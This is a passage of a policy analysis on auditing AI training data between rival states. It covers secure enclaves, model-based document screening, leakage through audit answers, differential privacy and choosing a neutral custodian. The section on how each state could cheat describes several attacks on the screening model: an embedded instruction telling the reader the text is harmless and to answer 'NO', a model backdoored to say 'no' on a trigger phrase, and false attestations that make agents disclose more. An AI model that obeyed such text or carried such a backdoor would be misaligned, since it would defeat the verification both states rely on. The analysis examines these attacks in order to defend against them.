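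On its own, the enclave kept the machine's operator out but did not stop the model from repeating secrets in its answers. When the researchers used automated methods to write hostile questions, between 49% and 100% of the answers revealed protected details, depending on the model and the task. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check every answer and rewrite any that leaked. This reduced the leak rate to at most 4%. Indirect requests to describe or spell out a secret still succeeded up to 5% of the time.

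The protection usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The exception was one model's score for comparing lists, which fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reported leak rates may be too low, because the model that judged whether an answer revealed a secret in different words was a copy of the model that had checked the answers, so both could miss the same leaks. A separate search for exact wording, which did not rely on the judge, also found few leaks. The other difficulty for State A is that the owner has to mark what is secret beforehand, which nobody could do by hand for 10 billion documents.

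Speed is also a problem. If a program reads only the documents that look relevant to a question, anyone who can see which ones it opens learns something about the question and the database. Duddu and He therefore had the model read every record in a fixed order and write a short note on each. An observer's chance of picking out a relevant record fell from 63% to 5%. The fastest model took 1.9 seconds per record, so one question about State A's whole corpus would take 1,000 H100s about seven months. In another task, answering eight questions at once cut the time per answer to 0.26 seconds. A similar gain here would shorten the search to about a month. Duddu and He consider their method impractical above 100,000 records.

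State B's audit could avoid much of that work. If the model only has to read every document and return "yes" or "no", it does not need to write notes, and the earlier estimate of six days for 1,000 chips is more realistic.

### Whether an agent can tell that it is safe

An agent representing State A might have to decide how much to reveal inside the enclave. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how agents make this decision. Ten language models played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question, with ten inventions and five runs of each case. The researchers varied what they told the agent about its surroundings, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

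| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of safety made the agents more open, and genuine-looking proof added very little on average, though models varied widely. When the attestation passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. A failed attestation made all ten models more guarded.

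There was no enclave, and the attestations were invented. A model's only information about its surroundings comes from its input, so whoever controls that input can supply false assurances of safety. State A should therefore not leave the attestation check to the agent.

### How each state could cheat a model

*Both states must accept the same reader.* State A would suspect a model made by State B of leaking, and State B would suspect a model made by State A of overlooking certain documents. An open model from a third country might be acceptable, and the enclave can hash its weights to show that nobody has replaced it. Hashing took about a minute in Duddu and He's tests. But a hash cannot show whether the model's maker trained it to answer "no" whenever its input contains a secret phrase.

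Each state could instead supply a model, and any document that either model flagged would go to human assessors. State B would then not depend on State A's model, and the limit of one bit per document would restrict what State B's model could leak. As with the hazard list, State B could aim its model at State A's secret reports instead of real hazards, so the agreement should limit the number of flags.

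*Documents can contain instructions.* State A could add a sentence to a prohibited document telling the reader that the text is a harmless exercise and that the correct answer is "NO". A person would find this suspicious, but a model may follow it. State A could also reword a prohibited document until the agreed reader passed it, much as it could to evade an overlap search. Shumailov and colleagues point out that anybody who has a model's weights can search privately for inputs that mislead it.

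As with the hazard list, State A should have to commit to its corpus before learning which model will read it. The states could pick the model at random from a list, or use one released after training finished. A trick that works on one model may still work on others, so State B should not rely on this precaution alone.

*Models make mistakes.* The states could measure how often a model misses prohibited documents by having the enclave mix known ones into the corpus without telling the model which they are. If the model catches all of 300 such documents, State B can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of documents like them. This result would not apply to documents that State A had deliberately disguised. The test documents would also have to look like the rest of the corpus, or the model might treat them differently.

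If the model answers only "yes", State B can't tell whether it found instructions for making a weapon or misread a cooking blog. State B would want an explanation, but that might quote State A's document. If the model explained 10,000 flagged documents and 2% of the explanations revealed a protected detail, State A would lose secrets from 200 documents. The explanations should therefore go to assessors inside the site, and only the final answer should leave it.

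### Dividing the work

Harack and colleagues doubt that a person could learn much from a whole training corpus beyond what the tools had already found. They think people would be more useful for reading shorter documents, and in disputes where an automated test has flagged something.

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 510 documents per reader per day | All 10 billion documents in about six days, with 1,000 chips |
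| Judgement | Can consider context and pursue something that nobody foresaw | Can apply one instruction to every document, but a document may mislead them |
| Secrecy | Remember what they read, and may talk or take bribes | Keep nothing after deletion, if the hardware works as intended |
| Accountability | Can explain a decision, testify and face punishment | Can repeat the reading for both states, but cannot bear responsibility for it |

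Because of the difference in coverage, a model would have to read first. The work left for people would depend on how many false alarms it raised. With the classifier described earlier, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, 100 assessors would face about 100 million pages of ordinary text and need almost eight years of working days. If a better model wrongly flagged only one harmless document in a million, and still caught 9,500 of the 10,000 prohibited ones, the assessors would have about 19,500 documents to read and could finish in less than a day.

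State A would then have to show a tiny share of its corpus to human readers, who could remember what they read, and it could ask for a say in choosing them. It might also want to withdraw a flagged document that contained an unrelated military secret. State B could accept a few such withdrawals if assessors from a third country read those documents instead. The number would have to be limited, because otherwise State A would withdraw the prohibited documents.

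## How much the answers reveal

State A can lose secrets during an audit in two ways. An attacker might defeat the enclave or rob the building and copy the documents. Or the audit might work as designed, but State B might infer more from truthful answers than State A meant to reveal. Perfect encryption would prevent only the theft. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork makes the same point about medical databases, where the leak "arises from correct operation of the database".

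### Counting the bits

If State B asks *k* yes-or-no questions, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so the answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities and carry at most *k* bits of information. Thirty answers can distinguish about a billion possibilities, and 34 are enough to identify any one of State A's 10 billion documents.

Baker and colleagues compare outputs of different sizes. The smallest useful output is a single bit, which tells the verifier whether the prover has complied. A few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or a small amount of training data, but that is far too small to hold a full dataset or the weights of a large model, which may take terabytes. State B's audit would output one bit if it gave one answer for the whole hazard list, or about 6 kilobytes if it gave a separate answer for each of the 50,000 passages.

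These figures are upper limits, and an expected answer reveals much less. If each passage had one chance in 1,000 of being in the corpus, the 50,000 answers would reveal about 570 bits on average. But State B writes the list, and if it wanted to spy, it would choose passages whose presence it could not predict.

The number of bits revealed also doesn't measure how sensitive the information is. A single bit can reveal whether State A has obtained the plans for State B's new submarine. The count must include every signal that State B can observe. A program that sometimes reports an error instead of "yes" or "no" has three possible outputs, so it can reveal up to 1.6 bits.

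### Guessing, subtracting and narrowing

State B can test any text it can guess. Suppose it knows the standard opening sentence of State A's missile-test reports, but not the details. With 365 dates, 10 types of missile and 12 test sites, the sentence has 43,800 possible versions, which would fit on a list of 50,000 passages. If the audit gives a separate answer for each passage, State B learns about every such test that the corpus records.

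A single answer for the whole list would slow State B but not stop it. After a "yes", it could submit half the versions at the next audit, then half of whichever group still contained a match, and so on. By the sixteenth audit it would know the date, missile and site of one test. This search is *adaptive* because each question depends on the previous answer.

Privacy researchers use the term *membership inference* for an attack that reveals whether a particular record is in a dataset. The two states cannot simply forbid it, because State B does the same thing when it checks for a hazardous passage. They can only control which texts State B may check for.

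A phrase search with unlimited questions would let State B read documents it could not guess in full. If it knows how a document begins, it can search for that opening followed by each letter of the alphabet, or a space, until it gets a match, and then move on to the next character. That takes at most 27 searches per character, so a sentence of 100 characters would take no more than 2,700, ignoring numbers and punctuation. State B has to see each answer before it asks the next question, so fixing the list of questions in advance would prevent this attack.

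Counts can also leak information when they are combined. Dwork gives the example of a medical database that refuses questions about individuals. An attacker asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. Both answers cover large groups, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Similarly, State B might learn that 41,306 of State A's documents mention sonar, and that 40,106 of those did not come from a certain naval laboratory. It would then know that the laboratory supplied the other 1,200. State B could also ask the same question before and after State A updated its corpus, and subtract to find out how many matching documents State A had added.

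### Rebuilding records from approximate counts

To limit what the counts reveal, the program could add a small random error to each one, but if it draws a new error every time, State B can repeat the question and average the answers. Averaging a hundred answers reduces the typical error to a tenth of its original size. The program could instead store its answers and reuse them, but State B could then reword the question. Dwork notes that if the query language is rich enough, no program can always determine whether two questions are equivalent.

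Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct a database from inexact answers without repeating a question. They considered a database of *n* records, each holding one secret bit, such as whether a document concerns weapons. The attacker may choose any group of records and ask how many of them have a 1, and each answer is wrong by at most *E*. An attacker who asks about every possible group can reconstruct the database, getting at most 4*E* records wrong.

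In the proof, the attacker goes through every possible database and rejects any whose counts differ from the answers by more than *E*. The true database is never rejected. Any other remaining database can differ from it in at most 2*E* of the records that are really 0 and 2*E* of those that are really 1, because a larger difference would have shown up in the count for that group. With 1,000 documents and errors of no more than 2, the attacker would get at most eight documents wrong.

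Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups that can be formed from 1,000 documents, but Dinur and Nissim also considered an attacker who asks far fewer questions. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, about *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen questions are enough to recover almost every record. For 1,000 documents, that means errors much smaller than 32 and roughly 100,000 questions. Later attacks needed fewer questions, and *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes one against Diffix, a real query system that adds noise to its answers. In a separate simulation with 100 records, the attack recovered more than 95% of them after 1,150 questions and more than 99% after 2,050.

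The result holds only if the attacker can pick out arbitrary groups of records and get fairly accurate answers about them. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, so an attacker cannot always tell which one is true. State B could not ask enough questions to reconstruct 10 billion records.

It could, however, focus on a small group, such as 100 documents with the naval laboratory's heading. An error of one or two in each count would barely protect them. An error of 100,000, the square root of 10 billion, would protect them completely but also hide a violation involving 10,000 prohibited documents.

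### What a rival could learn about State A

The ordinary totals that a verifier might request to check a quota could reveal a good deal about a state's interests, so State B could learn something valuable without reconstructing a single document.

| Answer | What State B might infer |
|---|---|
| Share of text in each language | Which countries State A's intelligence services watch |
| Documents from each source | Licences, partnerships, or databases that State A has stolen |
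| Share of text on each subject | Weapons programmes and research priorities |
| Change since the last audit | New interests, or a recent intelligence success |
| Share of duplicated or machine-written text | How State A's developers prepare their data |
| No documents on a particular weapon | State A may not know that it exists |

Some of these inferences would be wrong, because a large amount of Korean text might come from a spy agency or from a public archive of Korean novels. But State B could compare the totals with what its agencies already knew, so a figure that seems harmless alone may confirm a suspicion.

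Replacing the names of sources with code numbers would give little protection. Dwork recalls that the internet company AOL released search records after replacing its users' names with random strings. A reporter traced one search history to a woman in Georgia because the searches were distinctive. State B could recognise a source labelled "17" just as easily if the source contained 4.2 million documents and State B knew of an archive of that size.

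The same problem affects checks meant to catch disguised data. Baker and colleagues suggest examining how often different words or word fragments occur, tracing a sample of documents to public datasets, and measuring how well an existing model predicts the text. The detailed results would reveal a lot about the corpus. State A would be much safer if the program compared these results with agreed limits and released only "pass" or "fail".

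### Adding noise with a guarantee

*Differential privacy* limits what an answer can reveal about any one record. Dwork's definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them contains an additional record. A randomised program *K* gives ε-differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one document can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72. The limit holds whatever State B already knows and however much computing power it has. Dwork considers 0.01 or 0.1 suitable, and in some cases values up to about 1.1, but calls the choice a social question.

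The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the true answer, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues call the query's sensitivity. One document can change a count by at most 1. The program can therefore compute the true count and add a random number *z* from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε/2)e^(−ε|*z*|). Errors become rapidly less likely as they get larger.

Suppose State B asks how many prohibited documents are in the corpus. The program uses ε = 1 and raises an alarm if the noisy count is above 5. If the true count is zero, the program raises an alarm only if the noise exceeds 5, which happens with probability ½e⁻⁵.

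| Prohibited documents in the corpus | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 12 | 99.95% |

The test works very well when a corpus contains 12 prohibited documents, but almost as badly as possible when it contains only one. Adding a single prohibited document to a clean corpus makes an alarm 2.72 times as likely, which is the most the definition allows.

NIST reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have successfully deployed differential privacy, although a lack of standards makes vendors' promises hard to compare. LinkedIn's outside auditors also worked under it. These users wanted to learn about a population, whereas State B may want to find one document.

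The method also needs somebody to add the noise. Dwork and McSherry's early design assumes a trusted server that holds the data and the true answers. If State A ran the server, it could choose noise that cancelled an alarm, while State B could recover the true answers if it knew what noise to subtract. The enclave would therefore have to generate the noise itself, from random numbers that neither state could predict or see.

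Removing the trusted server would make the answers much less accurate. In a method called randomised response, a coin toss decides whether each record's bit stays true or is replaced with a random one, and the analyst corrects for the average effect. If this method were used to count the prohibited documents among State A's 10 billion, the estimate would have a typical error of about 87,000 documents, too large to reveal a violation involving 10,000.

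### When a treaty turns on one document

A better choice of noise would not resolve the conflict, because under any program with ε-differential privacy, one prohibited document can raise the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most e^ε. At the top of Dwork's range, that factor is 3. If the two states accept a false alarm in 1% of clean audits, State B can catch a single prohibited document at most 3% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would require an ε of at least 4.6, which would let one document make some answers 95 times as likely. The same limit applies to every record, so State A's secret reports would get no better protection than the prohibited document.

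A presentation on the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* describes the same difficulty, that noise has a bigger impact on small groups. This makes census figures less reliable for small communities, and under a treaty on pathogens it makes the rarest violations the hardest to detect.

Dwork shows that the noise on each answer must grow with the combined sensitivity of all the questions, so asking more questions makes each answer less accurate. If State B asks for 100 separate counts under a total ε of 1, the noise on each count typically grows to about 100, which would hide 12 prohibited documents.

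The exception is when each document can count towards only one passage on the list. Adding a document then changes only one of the 50,000 counts, by at most 1, so the program can release all the counts with no more noise than it would need for one. But with so many noisy counts, State B should expect about 170 false alarms from a clean corpus if the alarm is set above 5. Setting it above 14 would make even one false alarm unlikely, but State B could then be nearly certain of detecting a passage only if State A had used it in about 17 or more documents.

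Differential privacy also fails to hide much of what State A wants to protect, because its guarantee covers single records and weakens quickly for groups. For a group of *m* documents, the factor becomes e^(*m*ε). If 1,000 documents describe State A's submarine programme, a noisy count will reveal them almost as clearly as an exact one. Yet the same noise could hide a single recipe that State B needs to find.

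Dwork points out that totals can also expose someone who is not in the data. Suppose an attacker already knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women then reveals Turing's height, whether or not it contains a record of him. State B's intelligence agencies might well hold facts that they could combine with a total in the same way.

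### Exceptions for listed hazards

State A and State B could agree to protect every document except the prohibited ones. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) gives a mathematical version of this idea for a different problem, in which an agency wants to search a social network for terrorists, or for people with an infectious disease, without exposing anyone else's contacts.

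"Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search" divides the population into a targeted group and a protected group, and changes the definition of differential privacy so that its guarantee covers only the data of protected people. The agency searching for targets does not know beforehand who belongs to which group. It can find out by investigating people, but may investigate only a limited number. The algorithm starts from a known target and follows that person's contacts. When it runs out of contacts, it ranks the remaining people by how closely they are connected to known targets, and adds noise to the ranking. In simulations on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search without privacy protection.

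In an audit, the prohibited documents would be the targeted group. The program could report each one exactly and add noise to any answer that depended on the rest of the corpus, so a single prohibited recipe would be enough to raise an alarm. Nobody appears to have tried this on a training corpus.

Kearns and colleagues do not protect information about whether a person belongs to the targeted group. Under the exception, State A would likewise have no protection against revealing whether a listed document is in its corpus. That is acceptable if the list contains only hazards, but if State B has slipped in the missile-test sentences, it gets exact answers about those too. The arrangement would therefore depend on who approved the list.

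Their model also assumes that an investigation always establishes a person's true status. Readers of documents make mistakes, and a harmless document that they misclassified as prohibited would lose its protection. Finally, the guarantee covers only what outsiders can learn from the agency's published list or its later actions. The agency sees the whole network, and a custodian in the same position would see the corpus.

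An investigation budget would still be useful. The two states could agree that assessors may open at most 20,000 documents per audit, however many the software flags. That would be roughly enough to cover the 19,500 documents flagged by the more accurate classifier described earlier, and State A would know the maximum number of documents that people could read.

### Questions that State A cannot read

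An exception for listed hazards is dangerous because State A may not be allowed to read the list. Harack and colleagues describe this as a problem of who watches the watchers. In their example, a verifier examining a rival's AI model with secret test material could find out whether the model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so discover a weakness in the rival's military. A corpus audit could leak the same fact if State B asked whether State A had any labelled pictures of State B's camouflage.

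State A could demand to read every question and refuse the ones it disliked, but its refusals could also reveal information. Dwork notes that a database which blocks dangerous questions can leak information through its choice of what to block. If State A answered questions about chemistry and aircraft but refused those about submarines, State B would know to look into submarines. State A might also look guilty if it refused a reasonable question. Reading the questions would also give State A the hazard list.

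Harack and colleagues suggest five approaches, though they do not claim to have a complete solution. One is for neutral states or institutions to inspect the secret material, since both sides might trust them with somewhat more access. Another is for public software to examine the material without revealing it. A skilled state could design its questions to get past that software, but doing so would take effort. A third is for several organisations to write secret checking programs, with closer inspection if the programs disagree.

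The remaining suggestions depend on a precise declaration. State B might declare that each passage is between 200 and 1,000 characters long, explains a step in making a pathogen, and names no person, place or military unit. A program in the enclave could test the list against these rules and report to State A only whether the list passed. The missile-test sentences would fail because they name a site. The enclave could also replace randomly chosen parts of State B's material with public material written for the same purpose. If the search then behaved very differently, State A would have reason to doubt the declaration.

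State B should commit to its list before it learns exactly how the enclave will test the list. Otherwise it could write passages that passed the tests but still let it probe State A's secrets. If it had already committed to a list with such passages, it would have to risk exposure or refuse a test that looked reasonable. Each secret test works only once, though, because State B can prepare for it the next time.

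These checks are better at excluding crude espionage than careful espionage. A passage about growing bacteria might satisfy every rule and still come from a secret report on State A's vaccine research. Only someone who knew both the science and State A's archives could recognise it, and State A is unlikely to lend such a person to a neutral institution.

### When the question contains the secret

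Some audits need outside judgement because a program might flag a document that only a biologist can assess, or a chemical formula that only a laboratory can test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a prover could show that such a check succeeded without revealing the document or the formula. They prove that no method can do this for every such check, even if the verifier has more time than the original computation needed.

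In one of their examples, a company claims that an AI-designed drug molecule has certain properties, but wants to keep its structure secret. A sceptical partner could confirm the claim in a laboratory, but would need the structure or a sample. The company can lie about the test results unless the partner asks about the real molecule, and asking would reveal the structure.

The proof applies to outside judges in general and models their answers as random, so particular checks may still be possible. Chiesa and colleagues also propose a workaround in which the laboratory digitally signs each result. The company can then prove that it holds valid signed results for a molecule without revealing which molecule.

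State A could use the same method for flagged documents by showing them to an assessor, who would sign a verdict on each one. State A would then prove to State B that every flagged document in the committed corpus had a signed verdict of "harmless". State B would learn nothing more about the documents. But the assessor, acting as a custodian, would still read them, and both states would have to trust the assessor to judge honestly and protect the signing key.

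### What State A learns about State B

The answers can also reveal information about the verifier, State B. Bluemke and colleagues define output privacy to cover everyone who contributes data to a computation, which includes State B because it contributes its hazard list. Even if State A never sees the list, it may learn how long the list is, when State B last changed it, and how urgently State B wants another audit. If State B requests an audit two days after a secret meeting in State A's capital, State A might suspect that State B has an informant.

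State A can also run experiments, because it controls the corpus. Suppose it suspects that some of 50,000 texts are on the list. It could include half of them in a corpus, see whether the audit raises an alarm, and continue halving as State B did with the missile reports. Sixteen submissions would be enough to identify one listed text. In an audit after training, every alarm would expose State A to a charge of cheating. The risk of such probing is much greater under greenlighting, where State A submits its data for approval before training, because it could describe each rejection as an honest mistake and try again. An agreement should therefore limit resubmissions, and perhaps require a human review after the second rejection.

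State B's questions might reveal its sources as well. State A could give ten departments slightly different versions of the same report and include all ten in its corpus. If State B's list contained a stolen copy, and State A learned which version had matched, it would know which department had the spy. A single answer for the whole list would hide which version had matched, but a dispute might still expose the source. To prove that a match was genuine, State B might have to show the assessors a passage that it could have obtained only through espionage, and it might prefer to let a real violation pass.

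Hiding the result from State A would prevent some of these losses, but State B could then invent a violation. A compromise would be to send State A a commitment to the result at once and open it only if State B made an accusation. State A could then check that State B had not changed the answer, but would learn nothing from audits that led to no complaint. State B could still hint at the result by what it did next, such as asking for another audit.

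### Rationing the answers

No rule about the wording of questions can block every harmful combination of answers. Dwork notes that a computer cannot, in practice, check whether the answer to each new question would reveal a secret when combined with all the previous answers. The two states would therefore have to limit how many answers State B receives and how it can use them.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
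|---|---|---|
| Query budget | Long series of questions | A few well-chosen questions can still reveal a secret |
| Fixed questions | Searches that depend on earlier answers | State B has to wait before checking for a new hazard |
| Delayed answers | Fast adaptive searches | A violation may go unnoticed for months |
| Pooled answers | Learning which passage matched | State B cannot tell a minor violation from a serious one |
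| Review by both sides | Questions aimed at unrelated secrets | The reviewers see the questions, or have to trust a program that does |
| Logs | Misuse that somebody can recognise afterwards | Nobody can take back a leaked answer, and the log is itself sensitive |

A *query budget* can limit the number of bits or the total ε. Limiting bits is simpler and works with exact answers. If State B received one yes-or-no answer a month, it would have 60 bits after five years. Those bits could spell out only about a dozen letters of a document, but they would be more than enough to single out one document in 10 billion. Limiting ε controls how much the answers can depend on any one document, but makes them less accurate. Dwork describes a budget that never runs out because each question uses half of what remains. With a total ε of 1, the tenth question would get less than a thousandth of the budget,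 and its answer would typically be off by about 1,000 documents.

Fixed questions are the best protection against adaptive searches. State B would commit to its 50,000 passages at the start of the year and could not change them after seeing a result. But if a laboratory discovered a new way to make a pathogen in March, State B would not want to wait until January to search for it. The agreement could allow a small number of urgent additions, each with its own review.

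*Delayed answers* slow State B's learning but do not reduce what it eventually learns. Sixteen rounds of halving would take 16 months with monthly answers and 16 years with annual ones, and after 16 years State A's missile test would be of little interest. Delay suits an annual check on data State A has already used, but it would defeat the purpose of greenlighting, where State A's chips stand idle until the answer arrives.

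*Pooling* the results into one "yes" or "no" for the whole list leaves out detail that State B might not need. A "yes" is enough to start an investigation, and both states hope for a "no". Pooling also hides which passage matched, which protects State B's sources as well as State A's archives. Pooling over several countries would protect State A further, but State B might then learn only that, for example, one of ten treaty members had broken the rule, which would be nearly useless for enforcement.

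*Review by both sides* should require State A to approve or reject each type of question before State B submits a list, and to give reasons based on agreed categories. If State A reviewed the questions after looking up the answers, it could selectively refuse those that would embarrass it. *Logs* would help expose a pattern that looked innocent at first, such as a list that shrank by half at every audit. Both states could jointly guard the readable log until a dispute arose.

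For routine use, the safest combination would be one pooled answer to a fixed list of questions, checked against State B's declaration and released no more often than the agreement requires. Most of the leakage would then come from the follow-up to a "yes". Baker and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous result could prompt a request for clarification, then a more intensive check of the suspicious part. If that failed, the verifier could receive more detailed outputs with the prover's cooperation, and eventually more people could inspect the material directly.

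Each of these steps would reveal more of State A's secrets, even if the alarm was false. With the earlier ε = 1 test, a clean corpus would set off a false alarm about once in 300 audits, but a poorly chosen classifier could do so every time. The two states would need to agree in advance how many documents or kilobytes each step could release. They would also need a rule for ending an investigation that had found nothing, or State B could use one false alarm to obtain information that the query budget did not allow.

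## Who could serve as custodian between rival states

Even an audit that releases one answer a year needs someone to hold the encrypted corpus, guard the machines, approve the hazard list and rule on flagged documents. Nobody yet does any of these jobs for the AI data of two rival states. A custodian who took them on would have to pass five tests:

- *No stake in the result.* The custodian should gain nothing from a "yes" or a "no". A country that depends on State A's trade or State B's army fails this test, even if its officials are honest.
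- *Technical skill.* It has to review the search program, inspect the hardware and notice if somebody has tampered with a machine.
- *Security against major intelligence services.* Any site that holds the secrets of two powerful states will attract spies from both, and from other countries.
- *Protection from legal compulsion.* No court, police force or ministry should be able to order the custodian to open the data or hand over a key.
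- *Acceptance by both sides.* This has to last beyond the first result that one of them dislikes.

The tests for skill and neutrality conflict, because companies in the United States or China employ many of the engineers who could tell whether an AI server is genuine. A custodian that hires them may also acquire a stake in the outcome. A custodian that holds a full copy of the corpus must pass all five tests, but the tests can be less strict for one that holds a single share of a key, because losing that share would not expose anything.

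The table gives a rough assessment of six kinds of custodian.

| Candidate | Stake in the result | Skill and security | Legal compulsion | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | Usually trades with both rivals | Varies, and its spies may be the problem | Its own laws apply unless a treaty overrides them | Possible, but easily lost |
| Existing international body | Small, though its members pay for it | Used to inspections, but not to AI | Treaty immunities | Members would have to widen its mandate |
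| New treaty body | Small, if well designed | Would have to recruit and build from nothing | Treaty immunities | Requires long negotiations |
| Joint commission of the rivals | Two opposite stakes | High on both sides | Each half obeys its own government | High, until they disagree |
| Private firm or foundation | Depends on its owners and customers | Often high | Subject to its home country's laws | Low, if it is based in either rival |
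| Several holders with split keys | Differs between holders | A thief must rob several of them | Several governments would have to act | Depends on who holds the shares |

### What arms-control treaties did

Past treaties show whom states have accepted as inspectors. In June 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which analyzes 99 provisions for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It found that bilateral treaties use the two parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. The paper attributes this difference to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, whereas two countries can manage to inspect each other. A neutral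 secretariat solves that problem, and its findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

The record suggests that in a bilateral agreement, the United States and China would send their own inspectors rather than appoint a custodian. But the bilateral treaties named in the analysis (ABM, SALT I, INF and START) were all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% figure may partly reflect the habits of those two rivals. It also measures what states agreed to rather than what worked best.

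Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other extensive inspections. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could check for a banned missile without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads a document learns what it contains. Votkinsk is therefore a good precedent for guarding a data centre together, but a poor one for letting State B's experts read State A's files.

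Andersson Sundén and his co-authors focus mainly on a treaty with many members. They propose a new organisation to monitor it, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and advise against giving the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The organisation would rely first on continuous remote monitoring, with inspectors as a backstop. Institutional inspectors already use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. Some inspections would start automatically when computing activity looked unusual, because states are reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. A corpus audit could avoid the need for accusations more simply by taking place on fixed dates.

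Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why the comparison with arms control falls short.

Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. A corpus audit would need few specialists, however. Thirty people at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, about the price of the 1,000 chips that could read State A's corpus in a week. Two large states could easily pay that, but an international agency would struggle to justify paying some inspectors ten times as much as others.

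The procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have changed little since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. For a corpus audit, the rules on commitments, guards and keys could probably last for years. The hazard list and the models used to judge documents would need frequent replacement, so the custodian would need authority to replace them without renegotiating the treaty.

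AI chips are dual-use. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use. AI inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. An audit that searches training data for 50,000 exact passages avoids this difficulty, because each passage is either there or not. Enforcing a ban on "instructions for making a pathogen" would still require judgment, which would give considerable power to whoever interpreted the ban.

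### Switzerland and Crypto AG

Switzerland is seeking work of this kind. At Davos in January 2026, State Secretary Alexandre Fasel recommended the country as a host for other governments' data, citing its neutrality, stability and scientific expertise (session record in Digital Watch, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, 2026). *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026), on the government website About Switzerland, makes a similar case, citing the country's long tradition of mediation and the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. It also describes Alps, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, which is run by a national centre. Swiss researchers have used Alps to develop Apertus, a language model with openly available training data. Switzerland therefore has people who know how to assemble a corpus and a public body that can run large machines.

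The main evidence against Switzerland is the history of Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. American intelligence had an arrangement with the company's Swedish owner, and the American and West German services secretly bought it together in 1970. The company exported some machines with deliberately weak encryption, which its owners could break. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, and the company continued until its liquidation in 2018.

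A police investigation in 1994 and 1995 failed to establish who owned Crypto AG. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign spies owned it, but kept this from the country's political leaders. The full story emerged only after journalists obtained a secret American history of the operation. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, GPDel, then held its own inquiry and published its findings in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020).

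The committee found that the Swiss service had collected technical details and customer lists so that it too could break the weak machines' encryption, and that it later did so with the Americans' consent. The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what the company did. The cooperation was legal, but the committee thought it wrong that no defence minister before the one then in office had heard of it. It also found that the intelligence service had broken the rules by destroying some records of its dealings with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014.

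The committee's view of the law matters more to two states choosing a custodian than the old scandal does. In 2020, Swiss law still allowed the intelligence service and a foreign partner to use a Swiss company jointly to gather information about other countries. The committee noted that companies in Switzerland benefit from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign spies a reason to hide behind them. It asked the government to decide how much freedom the defence ministry should have in such operations. A treaty that placed a corpus in Switzerland would have to explicitly forbid these operations at the site. A minister's assurance would not be enough, since earlier ministers could have given one in good faith without knowing the truth.

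The affair seems to have done Switzerland little public damage. Swissinfo, the country's international broadcaster, found hardly any official reaction abroad, and the states that had been under surveillance were especially quiet. Their silence is weak evidence that they still trust Switzerland, because complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. A country can also lose acceptance as a neutral party for other reasons. Russia rejected Switzerland as an intermediary with Ukraine in 2022, saying that it was no longer neutral after adopting the European Union's sanctions.

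The committee believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could test the machines' security and even influence their design. Foreign buyers had relied on the company being Swiss. State A and State B should therefore insist on inspecting the machines they rely on, wherever those are located, so that they need to trust the host less.

### Singapore and the reach of foreign law

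Singapore also presents itself as a country that all sides can trust. Both American and Chinese AI companies have offices there, and its AI Safety Institute took part in the double-blind evaluation of Gemini. But *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes how the United States and China both put pressure on that position during 2026.

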